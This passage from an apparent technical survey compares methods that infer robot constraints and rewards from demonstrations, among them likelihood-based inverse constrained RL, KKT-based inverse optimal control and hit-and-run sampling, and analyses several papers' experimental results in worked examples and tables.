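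Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the frequencies of trajectories in the demonstrations and the frequencies that the model predicts. Adding a constraint lowers the divergence by exactly the average gain in log-likelihood per demonstration. In the three-path example it falls by $\ln(3/2)\approx 0.41$, whether there are ten demonstrations or a thousand. Because their measure doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations, the threshold is no stricter when data is scarce. Suppose the learner has only one demonstration, along path B, and uses their preferred threshold of 0.1. Forbidding A improves the fit by 0.41, and forbidding C then improves it by another 0.69, so the learner concludes that B is the only legal path.

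The same problem appeared in the simulations on a 9-by-9 grid. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned constraints reproduced the demonstrated behaviour closely, but many of them were false. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm correctly found forbidden states, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, but the goal was to the right, so an expert would rarely have made that move anyway.

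In their walking experiment, they recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot cells. They took the reward from earlier walks without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its cells, and it added three false constraints. Once it had forbidden enough cells to make walking anywhere on the obstacle unlikely, forbidding the remaining cells did little to raise the likelihood of the recorded walks.

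Mistakes in the demonstrations are a bigger problem, because the learner discards any candidate constraint that even one demonstration breaks. One speeding driver in a thousand is enough to stop it from learning a speed limit. The formula is also exact only when the result of each action is certain.

### Replacing the list with a neural network

Checking candidates one by one becomes impractical when states are continuous, as they are for most robots. Anwar and colleagues, whose 2020 paper appeared at a conference in 2021, replace the list with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ that rates each pair of state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The probability of a trajectory then becomes proportional to

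$$e^{R(\xi)}\prod_t \zeta(s_t,a_t).$$

The learner still knows the reward, but it doesn't need to know the dynamics, because it can find out what its current constraints imply by training an agent in a simulator. It alternates between two steps:

- **Policy update.** Train an agent to maximise the known reward while keeping its expected total of $1-\zeta$ below a very small bound.
- **Constraint update.** Compare the agent's trajectories with the expert's, and adjust the network to raise the ratings of what the expert did and lower the ratings of what the agent did.

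When the agent behaves like the expert, the two adjustments cancel on average and learning stops. If it behaves differently, it has usually found a way to earn reward that the expert didn't use, and the next update makes that behaviour less permissible.

Training a new agent after every small adjustment to the network would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues update the network several times on the same trajectories. They weight each step to correct for the fact that it was produced under an older version of the constraints. They train a new agent once the old and new constraints imply behaviour that differs too much. An extra term in the objective favours ratings close to 1, so that the network doesn't forbid more than necessary.

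In the likelihood, a rating above zero acts as a finite penalty. Multiplying a probability by 0.05 is the same as subtracting about 3 from the reward, since $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$. The network's output never reaches zero, so it can only approximate a prohibition. The learned rating behaves like a constraint because the policy update limits $1-\zeta$ rather than trading it against reward.

This distinction may help explain one of Anwar and colleagues' results. They trained simulated robots that earned reward for moving but were not allowed to go more than three units backwards. A comparison method that added $\ln\zeta$ to the known reward imitated the expert as well as their own method did. They then transferred the constraints each method had learned from a four-legged robot to a rolling robot with a different reward and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only the agents that used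 the constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method did as well as an expert. Agents with the comparison method's constraints broke no rules, but they earned less than agents trained without constraints, apparently because the comparison method had forbidden too much. The two methods also train their networks differently, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

Anwar and colleagues limited the network's input to position for the transfer to the rolling robot, because the two robots have little else in common. In doing so, they also specified that the rule depended on position rather than, say, joint angles.

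### When the reward is unknown too

If the learner doesn't know the reward, both terms of the log-likelihood can change. In the three-path example, the learner could now suppose that path A is legal but carries a penalty of 3. The normalising sum then falls from 3 to $2+e^{-3}$, and the log-likelihood rises by

$$10\ln\frac{3}{2+e^{-3}}\approx 3.81 .$$

The prohibition gained 4.05, about 0.25 more than the penalty, so ten demonstrations without path A are only 1.28 times as probable under the prohibition as under the penalty. The table shows how this ratio changes with the size of the penalty. Its last column gives the number of demonstrations, all avoiding A, needed to reach a ratio of 20.

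| Explanation | Gain from ten demonstrations | Chance of path A on each trip | Demonstrations needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 2.37 | 16% | 18 |
| Penalty of 3 | 3.81 | 2.4% | 122 |
| Penalty of 5 | 4.02 | 0.3% | about 890 |
| Penalty of 10 | 4.05 | 0.002% | about 132,000 |
| Prohibition | 4.05 | 0 | n/a |

A bigger penalty always fits these demonstrations better, and no finite penalty fits quite as well as the prohibition. A learner that can choose any penalty will therefore keep raising it until something other than the data limits it. A single demonstration along path A would rule out the prohibition, which makes that path impossible.

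With ten demonstrations, the learner's prior can easily outweigh the data. If the prior makes a penalty of 3 twice as probable as a prohibition, the penalty is still more probable afterwards, by about 1.6 to 1.

The choice of features can also determine whether the learner attributes the expert's behaviour to the reward or to a prohibition. If the reward may depend only on path length, and all three paths are equally long, no reward can explain why the expert avoids A, so the learner must infer a prohibition. If the reward may also depend on the floor covering, and only A crosses carpet, a reward that penalises carpet explains the same recordings without a prohibition.

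The order of the updates can also change whether a learner reports a constraint. With the threshold of 0.1 per demonstration, a learner that considers constraints first forbids A, because doing so improves the fit by 0.41. This leaves nothing for a penalty to explain. If the learner first fits a reward with a penalty of 3, forbidding A improves the fit by only another 0.025 per demonstration, which is below the threshold, so it reports no constraint.

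### Giving the reward nothing but a destination

An early joint method restricts the reward so much that constraints have to account for most of the expert's behaviour. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2020) divides a single demonstration into segments. Within each segment, the reward is 1 for reaching one state, the *subgoal*, and 0 everywhere else. The learner receives the geometry of the environment and a list of features, such as the distance between a tool and the centre of a pipe. It infers the number of segments and each segment's subgoal and constraints.

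A constraint keeps a feature $f$ near its average $\bar f$ over the segment:

$$|f(s)-\bar f|\le d .$$

Park and colleagues set the tolerance $d$ by hand, choosing a value that makes the results resemble the demonstration.

The likelihood assigns a probability to each action in a segment, given the segment's subgoal and constraints. This probability rises exponentially with the action's value for reaching the subgoal, which the learner computes as if moves into forbidden states were impossible. To choose the number of segments, the learner also assumes a *Dirichlet process prior*. Under this prior, a step joins an existing segment with a probability proportional to the number of steps already in it, and starts a new segment with a probability proportional to a constant $\eta$. A larger $\eta$ tends to produce more segments.

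The learner can't check every combination, so it uses *Gibbs sampling*, which repeatedly redraws one part of the explanation while keeping the rest fixed. It assigns each step to a segment given the current subgoals and constraints. Then, for each segment, it draws a subgoal from the segment's states and chooses to apply either all the candidate constraints or none, which saves computation. After many rounds, it keeps the combination that came up most often.

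Park and colleagues tested this on a task in which a robot arm slides a clamp along a pipe without touching it. Each method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe. The researchers then ran each method from 100 random starting positions on each of four simulated pipes and counted the successes. All the methods used the same kind of trajectory planner.

| What guided the planner | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
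|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward designed by hand | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Reward from maximum-entropy IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals without constraints | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgoals with constraints | 100 | 100 | 97–98 | 95–98 |

The ranges cover two values of $\eta$, 0.001 and 10. Subgoals copied from a straight pipe don't help much on a bent one, but a rule to stay aligned with the pipe's centre works on both.

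Park and colleagues also ran the method on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. It learned from simulated demonstrations on a straight pipe and a pegboard with two holes. The real arm then passed a clamp along a pipe with several bends and inserted a screwdriver into a pegboard while keeping it at the right angle. They describe both attempts as successful but don't give the number of trials.

One possible criticism is that the flexible division into segments makes constraints harder to identify, because each constraint depends on which steps end up in its segment. Suppose the clamp stays exactly on the pipe's centre line for ten steps, and the learner wrongly adds two earlier steps, taken 6 cm away from the line. The average distance becomes 1 cm, so with a tolerance of half a centimetre, the segment breaks the constraint that the ten correct steps should have supported. The learner would have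 to drop the constraint or treat the two extra steps as a separate segment. Very short segments can lead the learner to infer false constraints, because nearly every feature stays constant over a few steps.

Subgoals can also replace constraints altogether. A robot that goes around the marked zone may be avoiding forbidden ground, or it may be heading for a subgoal at the corner of the zone and then for the charger. On a new floor plan, the robot with the subgoal would still visit the old corner, even if the direct route from there crossed the zone. The value of $\eta$ affects which explanation the learner selects. In the clamp tests, raising it from 0.001 to 10 increased the number of subgoals from two to eight but hardly affected the success rate. The blurring therefore did little harm there, though the tests counted successful passes and did not check whether the learner had recovered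 the constraints correctly.

### Constraints in an outer loop, rewards in an inner loop

Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*, learn a reward and a constraint for the whole demonstration. Several experts work together, and several learners each see some of the recordings. The learners exchange their estimates but not the recordings. They know the dynamics and that the constraints are hard, and they infer everything else as weights on features they chose in advance. The reward is a weighted sum of one set of features, with weights $\omega_r$, and the constraint cost is a weighted sum of another, with weights $\omega_c$ between 0 and 1.

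The method has two levels. At the outer level, it looks for the constraint weights that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

$$\max_{\omega_c}\ \sum_{j}\sum_t \gamma^t\ln \pi_{\omega_c}(a_t^j\mid s_t^j).$$

At the inner level, it finds the policy $\pi_{\omega_c}$ that goes with those constraint weights:

$$\pi_{\omega_c}=\arg\max_\pi\ H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_r(\pi)=\hat\mu_r,\quad J_{\omega_c}(\pi)=\hat b_{\omega_c}.$$

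Here $H$ is the entropy of the policy's choices. The first condition requires the policy to accumulate as much of each reward feature, on average, as the experts did. The second requires its average constraint cost to equal the experts' under the current weights. The inner level finds the most random policy that meets both conditions. Each condition has a multiplier, and those for the reward features are the learned reward weights $\omega_r$.

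In the inner loop, each learner averages its neighbours' estimates of the multipliers, then adjusts them according to the difference between the policy's totals and the demonstrated totals. In the outer loop, it makes the same comparison for the constraint features and adjusts the constraint weights. It then restricts these weights to the range from 0 to 1 and averages them with the other learners' weights.

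Liu and Zhu prove that the learners end up with the same constraint weights and that these weights approach a stationary point of the outer problem, where no small change in the weights improves the likelihood to a first approximation. This doesn't guarantee that the method finds the true pair of reward and constraint, or even the pair with the highest likelihood. The error bound also shrinks very slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log K}$ for $K$ inner steps, so halving its value at 100 steps takes 100 million steps.

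The likelihood can't provide the missing guarantee, because the constraint enters it as a penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that the policy from the inner problem maximises the reward minus the constraint cost, plus entropy. The ambiguity between reward and cost remains if the features allow it. If no demonstration enters a forbidden cell, the target for its cost is zero. A maximum-entropy policy with a finite multiplier would still enter a reachable cell occasionally, so the cell has only a finite penalty after any finite number of steps.

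Liu and Zhu tested the method on the 9-by-9 grid from Scobee and Sastry, with three experts who had to avoid obstacles and each other. Each expert's actions failed 20% of the time. The experts collected an average reward of 2,003.

| Learner | True reward given | Reward collected | Learned constraints that were false | True constraints missed | Error in reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, four learners | no | 1,873–1,891 | 0% | 18% | 75% |
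| Joint, one learner with all the data | no | 1,885 | 0% | 18% | 73% |
| Greedy method of Scobee and Sastry | yes | 1,162 | 18% | 24% | n/a |
| Greedy method adapted to chance | yes | 1,777 | 9% | 12% | n/a |

The joint learners imitated the experts well and reported no false constraints, although they had less information than the greedy methods. The constraints they missed included bans on actions that the experts would rarely have taken anyway. But their reward weights were far from the true ones. The last column divides the distance between the learned and true weights by the length of the true weight vector, so a learner that set every weight to zero would have an error of 100%. Some of the error may come from scale, since rescaling all the weights together changes this measure but not which behaviour is best. Even so, collecting about 94% of the experts' reward is weak evidence that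 a learner has found their reward function.

In a second test, people flew pairs of simulated drones to opposite doors of a room with obstacles. Policies learned from nine recorded pairs of flights reached the doors without a collision 97% of the time. About 3% of the learned constraints were false, and none of the true ones were missing. Nobody could check the learned reward because the pilots' true reward was unknown.

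The features in the drone test strongly influenced which behaviour the learners attributed to the reward and which to constraints. The reward depended on a weighted sum of the drone's coordinates, so it could only rise steadily in one direction and couldn't single out an obstacle in the middle of the room. But each cell had its own constraint feature, so the learners had to attribute any detour around such an obstacle to a constraint. They would probably have done the same if a pilot had avoided a cell out of habit.

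### Later changes to the joint problem

A follow-up by Liu and Zhu (2023), *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations*, swaps the two levels, putting the reward in the outer problem and the constraints in the inner one. The learners receive the demonstrations one after another instead of all at once. Liu and colleagues say that this version is still ambiguous. Linear features give the inner problem a unique solution, but only for the reward that the outer problem supplies.

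Liu and colleagues also describe transferable constraint learning, a method that Jang and others published in 2023. It infers one total reward from the demonstrations and assigns as much of it as possible to a task reward, which may use only features that the designer has marked as relevant to the task. The remainder becomes the constraint part. The designer's list of features directly determines this division. If the list leaves out something the expert merely preferred, that preference ends up in the constraint part and carries over to every new task. The constraint part is also added to the reward, so it works as a penalty unless someone turns it into a limit.

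The joint learner that Shah and colleagues proposed in 2026 uses different evidence, combining demonstrations from experts who have different preferences but share the same forbidden cells.

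## Dividing behaviour by the conditions for an optimal path

Likelihood methods compare a demonstration with everything else the expert might have done. Control engineers more often check whether a small change to the recorded path would have improved it. If that path was the best one available, any small change that lowers the task cost must break a limit. A learner can test this condition at every step of a recording, without listing the alternatives or training an agent to find them.

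Checking step by step also helps separate the cost from the constraints, because the same task cost applies along the whole path, while a constraint affects the optimality conditions only at the steps where the path touches it. So some parts of a recording may reveal the cost and other parts the constraint.

### The four conditions

Let $z$ be the whole recorded path and $J(z)$ its task cost. The path must satisfy some limits $g_i(z)\le 0$, such as staying outside an obstacle, and some equations $h(z)=0$, such as the robot's dynamics. The KKT conditions describe a path that no small permitted change can improve:

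- *Primal feasibility*: $g_i(z)\le 0$ and $h(z)=0$. The path obeys every limit and equation.
- *Dual feasibility*: $\lambda_i\ge 0$. The multiplier of a limit is never negative, because a limit can push a path back but can't pull it closer.
- *Complementary slackness*: $\lambda_i\,g_i(z)=0$. A limit pushes only if the path touches it.
- *Stationarity*: $\nabla J(z)+\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(z)+\nu^{\top}\nabla h(z)=0$. The slope of the cost and the pushes from the limits and equations cancel out.

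The same rules describe a marble on a tilted tray. The marble rolls downhill until it reaches the rim, which pushes back as hard as the slope pushes the marble outwards. Away from the rim, the marble can rest only where the tray is flat. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ corresponds to the rim's force. The numbers $\nu$ play the same role for the equations, but can have either sign.

If the constraints satisfy a technical regularity condition, the conditions hold for every path that is a *local optimum*, meaning that no small permitted change improves it. The reverse is true only for some problems, mainly convex ones. For example, a robot that takes the long way round a building may satisfy all four conditions because every small change to its route makes the route worse, even if there is a much shorter route on the other side.

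In ordinary optimal control, an engineer knows the cost and the limits and solves for the path. *Inverse optimal control* starts from the path and searches for costs, limits and multipliers that satisfy the optimality conditions. If the cost is a weighted sum of known terms and the limits are also known, stationarity is a set of linear equations in the weights and multipliers that a computer can solve easily. Unknown limits make the search harder because each multiplier then multiplies another unknown. A cost of zero everywhere fits any path, just as a zero reward does in IRL, so methods fix the scale, for example by making some of the weights sum to 1.

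### One observation, two explanations

The smallest possible example already shows how the conditions divide behaviour between a preference and a limit. An expert chooses a number $x$ by solving

$$\min_x\;(x-a)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le b .$$

The expert wants $x$ to be as close as possible to a target $a$ but may not go above $b$. The learner observes $x=1$ and knows neither $a$ nor $b$. The four conditions become

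$$1\le b,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda(1-b)=0,\qquad 2(1-a)+\lambda=0 .$$

Stationarity gives $\lambda=2(a-1)$. If the multiplier is zero, then $a=1$. The expert is exactly on target, and the limit may be anything from 1 upwards. If the multiplier is positive, complementary slackness forces $b=1$, and the target may be any number above 1. A target below 1 would need a negative multiplier, so the conditions exclude it. (An expert who wanted less than 1 would simply have chosen less.)

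The two-action example had the same two explanations, but here the expert never acts at random and the learner sees $x$ perfectly, so noise doesn't cause the ambiguity.

Now suppose a known change in the task lowers the target by 1, while the limit stays the same. If $a$ was 1, the new target is 0 and the expert moves to $x=0$. If $a$ was 3, the new target is 2, which is still above the limit, so the expert stays at $x=1$. The change therefore distinguishes $a=1$ from $a=3$, but not $a=3$ from $a=4$, because an expert whose target was 4 also stays at $x=1$.

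After observing $x=1$ twice, the learner can infer that the limit is 1 and that the original target was at least 2. This is enough for it to respect the limit, but to determine the target it must observe the expert choosing a value below the limit. Lowering the original target by 2.5 would distinguish an expert with $a=3$, who would then choose 0.5, from one with $a=4$, who would still choose 1.

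### Drawing candidate limits around the data

A recorded movement contains many such observations, some at a limit and some away from it. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2018) uses them all in one calculation. The learner is given the dynamics and the form of the task's cost function, and infers the function's weights and the limits.

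The learner first draws the *convex hull* of the data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded state and action. Each flat face of the hull is a candidate limit. The learner then solves the KKT conditions for the cost weights and the multipliers together, adds up each candidate's multipliers over the recording, and keeps the candidates whose total exceeds a threshold. It can't simply keep the faces that the expert touches, because the expert automatically obeys every candidate and touches each one somewhere. A total of zero means that the expert would have turned back at that face even without the limit.

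Because the candidates are fixed before the search starts, the problem is convex whenever the cost is linear in its weights, so a solver can find the best overall fit. For optimal, noise-free recordings, some combination of weights and multipliers always satisfies the conditions, but it need not be the true one. If the only observation is $x=1$, the hull is a single point and the candidates are $x\le 1$ and $x\ge 1$. For any target, one of these constraints can balance the cost gradient, so every target fits perfectly, even those below 1. The method therefore needs recordings that are sometimes away from the limits. It also can't describe an obstacle in the middle of a room, because a hull around paths on both sides would include the obstacle.

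Menner and colleagues' method can also learn from part of a movement. Any piece of an optimal path is itself the best way to get from its start to its end, so the learner can cut out a piece, fix its start and end points, and ignore the rest.

They first tested this on a simulated pendulum whose controller could apply at most 5 newton-metres of torque. The learner received two-second pieces of the recording. Pieces that began in the first 0.96 seconds included torque at the upper limit, and the learner correctly identified a limit of 5. In later pieces the largest torque was below 5, the multiplier was zero, and the learner correctly reported no limit. It recovered the cost weights closely from every piece. A version without the candidate limits recovered the weights from the later pieces but got them wrong for the pieces that reached the limit. The torque never reached its lower limit, and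 the learner found no evidence for one.

In the second test, three volunteers each held one end of a jointed wooden object while a robot moved the other end. The volunteer then brought two of the object's joints back to set angles. Each volunteer did this 15 times. The learner used only the first 1.2 seconds of each movement, because the volunteers later made small corrections that didn't look like the execution of a plan. Menner and colleagues tested the learned model by leaving out one movement at a time and predicting it from the others.

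| Volunteer | Error without limits | Error with limits | Total multiplier, shoulder angle | Total multiplier, elbow angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96° | 0.78° | 22.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.26° | 2.45° | 11.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.87° | 1.56° | 3.50 | 0 |

Adding limits cut the average error by 17% to 25%, though the differences are smaller than the spread between movements. The prediction also starts and ends at the measured positions, which makes a low error easier to reach.

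Nobody knows these volunteers' true costs or limits, and the shoulder limits may not be real. The task cost contains only the object's two target angles and the speed of the volunteer's joints, with no term for shoulder position. If a volunteer merely found some shoulder angles uncomfortable, the learner could represent that only as a limit. The choice of threshold also affects which limits are kept. Menner and colleagues kept candidates with a total of at least 0.001, which narrowly excluded volunteer 1's limit on elbow acceleration, at 0.00087.

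### What every explanation agrees on

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, handle obstacles, which a convex hull can't. The learner is given the dynamics as explicit equations, the start, the goal, any other known limits, and the form of both the cost and the unknown constraint, for example that the expert avoids a box. It isn't given the positions of the box's sides, and it may not be given the weights in the cost.

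A point is outside a box if it is beyond at least one of the box's sides. The learner therefore needs a yes-or-no variable for each point and each side, which records whether the point is outside because of that side. With these variables, the KKT conditions become a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Standard solvers can search such a program completely, although large ones take a long time. If the learner doesn't know how many boxes there are, it starts with one and adds another whenever the solver proves that no arrangement of the current boxes satisfies the conditions.

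The program usually has many solutions. Instead of choosing one, the learner can check what is true in all of them. To find out whether a point is safe, it adds the requirement that the point be unsafe and runs the solver again. If no solution remains, the point is safe under every explanation of the demonstrations. Requiring the point to be safe tests in the same way whether it is unsafe under every explanation. If solutions remain in both cases, the answer is "unsure". When the cost weights are unknown, the solver searches over them as well, so a definite answer holds for every cost that the learner's assumptions allow.

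In the scalar example, every explanation has a limit of at least 1, so $x=0.5$ is certainly safe. The point $x=1.5$ is undecided, because it is allowed if $a=1$ and $b=2$ but forbidden if $b=1$. If the learner also knows that the target is at least 2, even without knowing its exact value, then the limit must be active, so $b=1$ and $x=1.5$ is certainly unsafe. Knowing that $a$ is exactly 1 would leave $x=1.5$ undecided, since the limit would then have no effect on the expert.

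Chou and colleagues prove that definite answers are correct. The true constraint satisfies the conditions, so it is always among the solutions, and whatever holds for all solutions holds for it. The proof requires the demonstrations to be local optima and the assumed form of the constraint to be exactly right. If the cost is unknown, the true cost must also be among those the learner considers.

That last requirement gives the engineer a reason to allow a wide range of costs, but if the range is too wide, the learner may learn nothing about which areas are safe. Chou and colleagues show this with two recorded paths that bend around a box on a plane. They first gave the cost two weights, for horizontal and vertical movement, each between −5 and 5. Negative weights reward longer paths, so an expert who likes long paths could have produced the recordings with no box present. The learner therefore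 could not classify any area as safe or unsafe. They then used 20 weights, all between 0.001 and 5, so that every term penalised movement. The learner recovered the box completely, despite having more unknown weights, because these costs could not reward longer paths.

Relying on local optima also limits what the learner can infer about unsafe areas. In another example, a path bends around a large box and touches it only at the bend. A thin line at that spot could hold the path in place just as well, so the learner couldn't call any area unsafe. The earlier approach of sampling higher-reward trajectories would mark more of the box as unsafe, because it also considers distant routes. But if the expert overlooked such a route, that approach can mark permitted ground as forbidden.

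The larger tests were in simulation. In one, people used virtual reality to demonstrate how a seven-jointed robot arm should serve drinks at a bar. Five imperfect demonstrations were enough to recover 15 numbers describing the bar top, the cabinet, the permitted angles of the glass and a space around the customer. The method was given the cost, which was the length of the path in joint angles, so it learned only the constraints. Keeping out of the customer's space is arguably a matter of manners, but because path length was the only cost, the method could represent it only as a prohibition.

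The other large test did not give the learner the exact cost. In it, a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, carried a fragile load between buildings. The learner had to infer 23 constraint parameters from six optimal, computer-generated flights. For each weight in the cost, it was given only a range of 0.01 to 3, when the true value was always 1. It still did better overall than a comparison method that sampled lower-cost trajectories and was given the exact cost. None of the possible costs could include a penalty for flying near buildings, so the learner never had to distinguish such a penalty from a no-fly zone.

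*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) extends this approach to cases where most of the space stays undecided. It assigns probabilities to the constraints that fit the demonstrations and plans paths that are safe with a chosen probability.

### Paths that are only nearly optimal

Real demonstrations never satisfy the KKT conditions exactly. The usual remedy is to minimise the *residual*, the amount by which they fail.

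Even small inaccuracies can hide a limit. Suppose an expert wants to go as far as possible and must stop at a wall at 1, but three recordings end at 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00. The learned limit can't be below 1.00, because the expert went that far. If the learner enforces complementary slackness exactly, only the recording that ends at 1.00 touches the limit. In the other two, the expert appears to have stopped for no external reason, so the cost has to account for the stops. Menner and colleagues enforce slackness exactly and relax only stationarity. Chou and colleagues relax both, so a near miss counts as a small violation rather than as proof that no limit applied. But they lose the guarantee, because nobody knows in general how a given loss of optimality translates into violations of the conditions.

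An inaccurate model of the robot has a similar effect. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) infers constraints by minimising a KKT residual. It tests this method on a simulated arm whose physics are more complicated than the learner's equations. A controller steered the gripper near, but not exactly along, an optimal path, and the residual was higher than for optimal demonstrations. Counterfactual KKT, the method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learns the dynamics from the demonstrations instead, but its main version is given the reward.

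### Fitting the cost where no constraint acts

In *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024) assume that the unknown constraints affect only parts of each demonstration. The learner finds the unaffected parts, fits the cost to them, and then uses that cost to locate the constraints.

The learner knows the dynamics, the start and goal, and the limits on speed and acceleration. It has to infer rectangular obstacles and the weights of a quadratic task cost,

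$$J=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_k x_k^{\top}Q\,x_k+\sum_k u_k^{\top}R\,u_k\Big),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the control input, $Q$ contains the weights on the state and $R$ the weights on control effort. The diagonal entries of $Q$ sum to 1, which fixes the scale. The method has four steps:

1. Take every run of three consecutive points in a demonstration. For each run, find the $Q$ and $R$ that come closest to satisfying stationarity as if there were no unknown obstacles.
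2. Reduce each estimate to a single number by dividing out the scale of $R$ and adding up the diagonal of the result. Runs that follow the cost alone should give similar numbers. Use a statistical test to find outliers, and treat them as places where an unknown constraint acts.
3. Pool the remaining runs from all demonstrations and fit one $Q$ and one $R$ to them.
4. Fix this cost, put the unknown obstacles back into the KKT conditions, and solve a mixed-integer program for their position and size.

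The scalar example shows why this can work. Suppose the target is 3, the limit is 1, and the target shifts by a known amount at each of six recorded steps. If the learner assumes there is no limit, it can calculate the target at each step by subtracting the shift from the observed $x$.

| Known shift of the target | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
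| Target inferred without a limit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Four steps imply a target of 3, and the last two are outliers. The learner discards the outliers and estimates the target as 3. It then returns to them and, using that target, finds multipliers of 2 and 4, both of which a limit at 1 explains.

Step 4 needs extra conditions because recordings consist of separate points. A path can round the corner of an obstacle between two recorded points and never touch the adjacent side, so the recording doesn't determine where that side is. Chaubey and colleagues require such a side to lie at or beyond the point where the path touched the obstacle, within a small margin.

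### How small errors in the cost affect the constraints

Chaubey and colleagues tested the method in eight simulated scenarios, in which an object moved freely on a plane around one to three obstacles. Each scenario had two to six demonstrations with different starts and goals. They compared the learned obstacles with the true ones by *intersection over union*, the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. A score of 1 is a perfect match. A run counted as converged if the solver found a feasible solution within ten minutes.

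With learned costs, all eight runs converged and the overlap was 0.994, the same as when the learner received the true cost. Chaubey and colleagues then simulated an engineer guessing the cost slightly wrong. They skipped the cost-learning steps and supplied the true weights, but added a small amount to the weight on horizontal position and subtracted the same amount from the weight on vertical position.

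| Change in the horizontal weight | Runs converged | Average overlap | Scenarios recovered (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.010 | 3 of 8 | 0.494 | 4 |
| −0.005 | 3 of 8 | 0.744 | 6 |
| −0.001 | 4 of 8 | 0.744 | 6 |
| 0 (true cost) | 8 of 8 | 0.994 | 8 |
| +0.001 | 6 of 8 | 0.869 | 7 |
| +0.005 | 3 of 8 | 0.494 | 4 |
| +0.010 | 3 of 8 | 0.244 | 2 |
| +0.020 | 1 of 8 | 0.242 | 2 |
| Learned cost | 8 of 8 | 0.994 | 8 |

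The last column is an inference, because Chaubey and colleagues don't explain how they averaged runs that failed to converge. They also report an F1 score, which combines the share of the learned area that is truly forbidden with the share of the forbidden area that the learner found. This score stays above 0.98 in every row, even where the learner found on average only a quarter of the forbidden area, so the two averages can't cover the same runs. For a single run, an F1 score of $F$ corresponds to an overlap of $F/(2-F)$. In the row for +0.020, the reported score of 0.983 gives 0.967, and two eighths of that is 0.242, which is the reported overlap. The same calculation, using the counts in the last column, reproduces the overlap in every other row to within rounding.

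If this reading is right, a small error in the cost leads the learner to recover the obstacles almost perfectly in some scenarios and miss them altogether in others, rather than blur every obstacle slightly. The gap between 0.744 and 0.869 is then due to a single scenario, so the direction of the error may not mean much. The inferred counts also differ from the numbers of converged runs, which suggests that some runs that didn't find a solution in time still contributed to the averages.

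A plausible reason for the sensitivity is that a wrong cost leaves a remainder in the stationarity condition at every step, even far from any obstacle. The solver can reduce this remainder only by letting an obstacle push on the path at that step, and it may place a false obstacle to do so. Chaubey and colleagues don't list the original weights, so it's unclear how large an error of 0.001 is relative to each one.

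The experiment is good evidence against guessing the cost, but weaker evidence that learning it solves the problem in practice. The simulated experts minimised exactly the kind of quadratic cost that the learner assumed, without noise, and the learned weights differed from the true ones by less than a trillionth. The perfect score therefore shows mainly that the equations have the right solution and that the solver can find it. A cost learned from a person's demonstrations would contain some error, and the middle rows of the table suggest that even a small error could matter.

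### A robot arm and a missed assumption

Chaubey and colleagues also tried the method on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm held a cup, and a person guided it by hand to tip a ball from the cup into a bucket. The learner represented the movement by the cup's sideways position and angle, and had to infer which combinations the person avoided.

The outlier test wrongly flagged many runs of points where no constraint acted, because the person's movement there was slightly inefficient. In one demonstration, the numbers for these runs were about as unusual as those for the runs where the constraint did act. The test still caught most of the points affected by the constraint. Chaubey and colleagues report that the learner found the constraint correctly and produced new movements that copied the task. They credit this partly to having several demonstrations, which left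 enough usable points despite the false alarms. They don't give a success rate for the new movements, and they name the outlier test as one of the method's main limitations.

Discarding a good step by mistake does less harm than missing a step at the limit. In the scalar example, discarding one of the four good steps still leaves a target of 3. If the learner instead misses one of the two steps at the limit, it averages that step's implied target of 2 with the four good ones and infers a target of 2.8. It then has to explain small discrepancies at steps where no constraint was active.

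The method fails if a constraint acts throughout the demonstration. Suppose a driver would like to go faster but keeps exactly to the speed limit for the whole recording. Every part of the drive suggests the same preferred speed, so the method infers that the driver likes that speed and finds no limit. To detect the limit, it would need a stretch where the driver chose to go slower.

The outlier test also assumes that only a constraint can make behaviour unusual at one place. If an expert steps around a patch of carpet to keep it clean, a quadratic cost can't represent that preference, so the last step of the method searches for an obstacle.

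## When a preference is learned as a prohibition

Many methods for inferring constraints depend on a rule from the 2018 paper by Chou and colleagues: if the expert didn't take a path that would have earned more reward, something on that path must be forbidden. The rule holds only if the learner scores paths as the expert does and the expert always takes the best permitted path. Otherwise the learner may treat a path as forbidden when the expert merely liked it less or never noticed it.

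### What a better path proves

Chou and colleagues find better paths by *hit-and-run sampling*. The algorithm starts with a path that has a lower cost than the demonstration and obeys every known limit. It then repeatedly changes the path in a random direction, by a random amount that keeps the path within those limits and its cost below the demonstration's.

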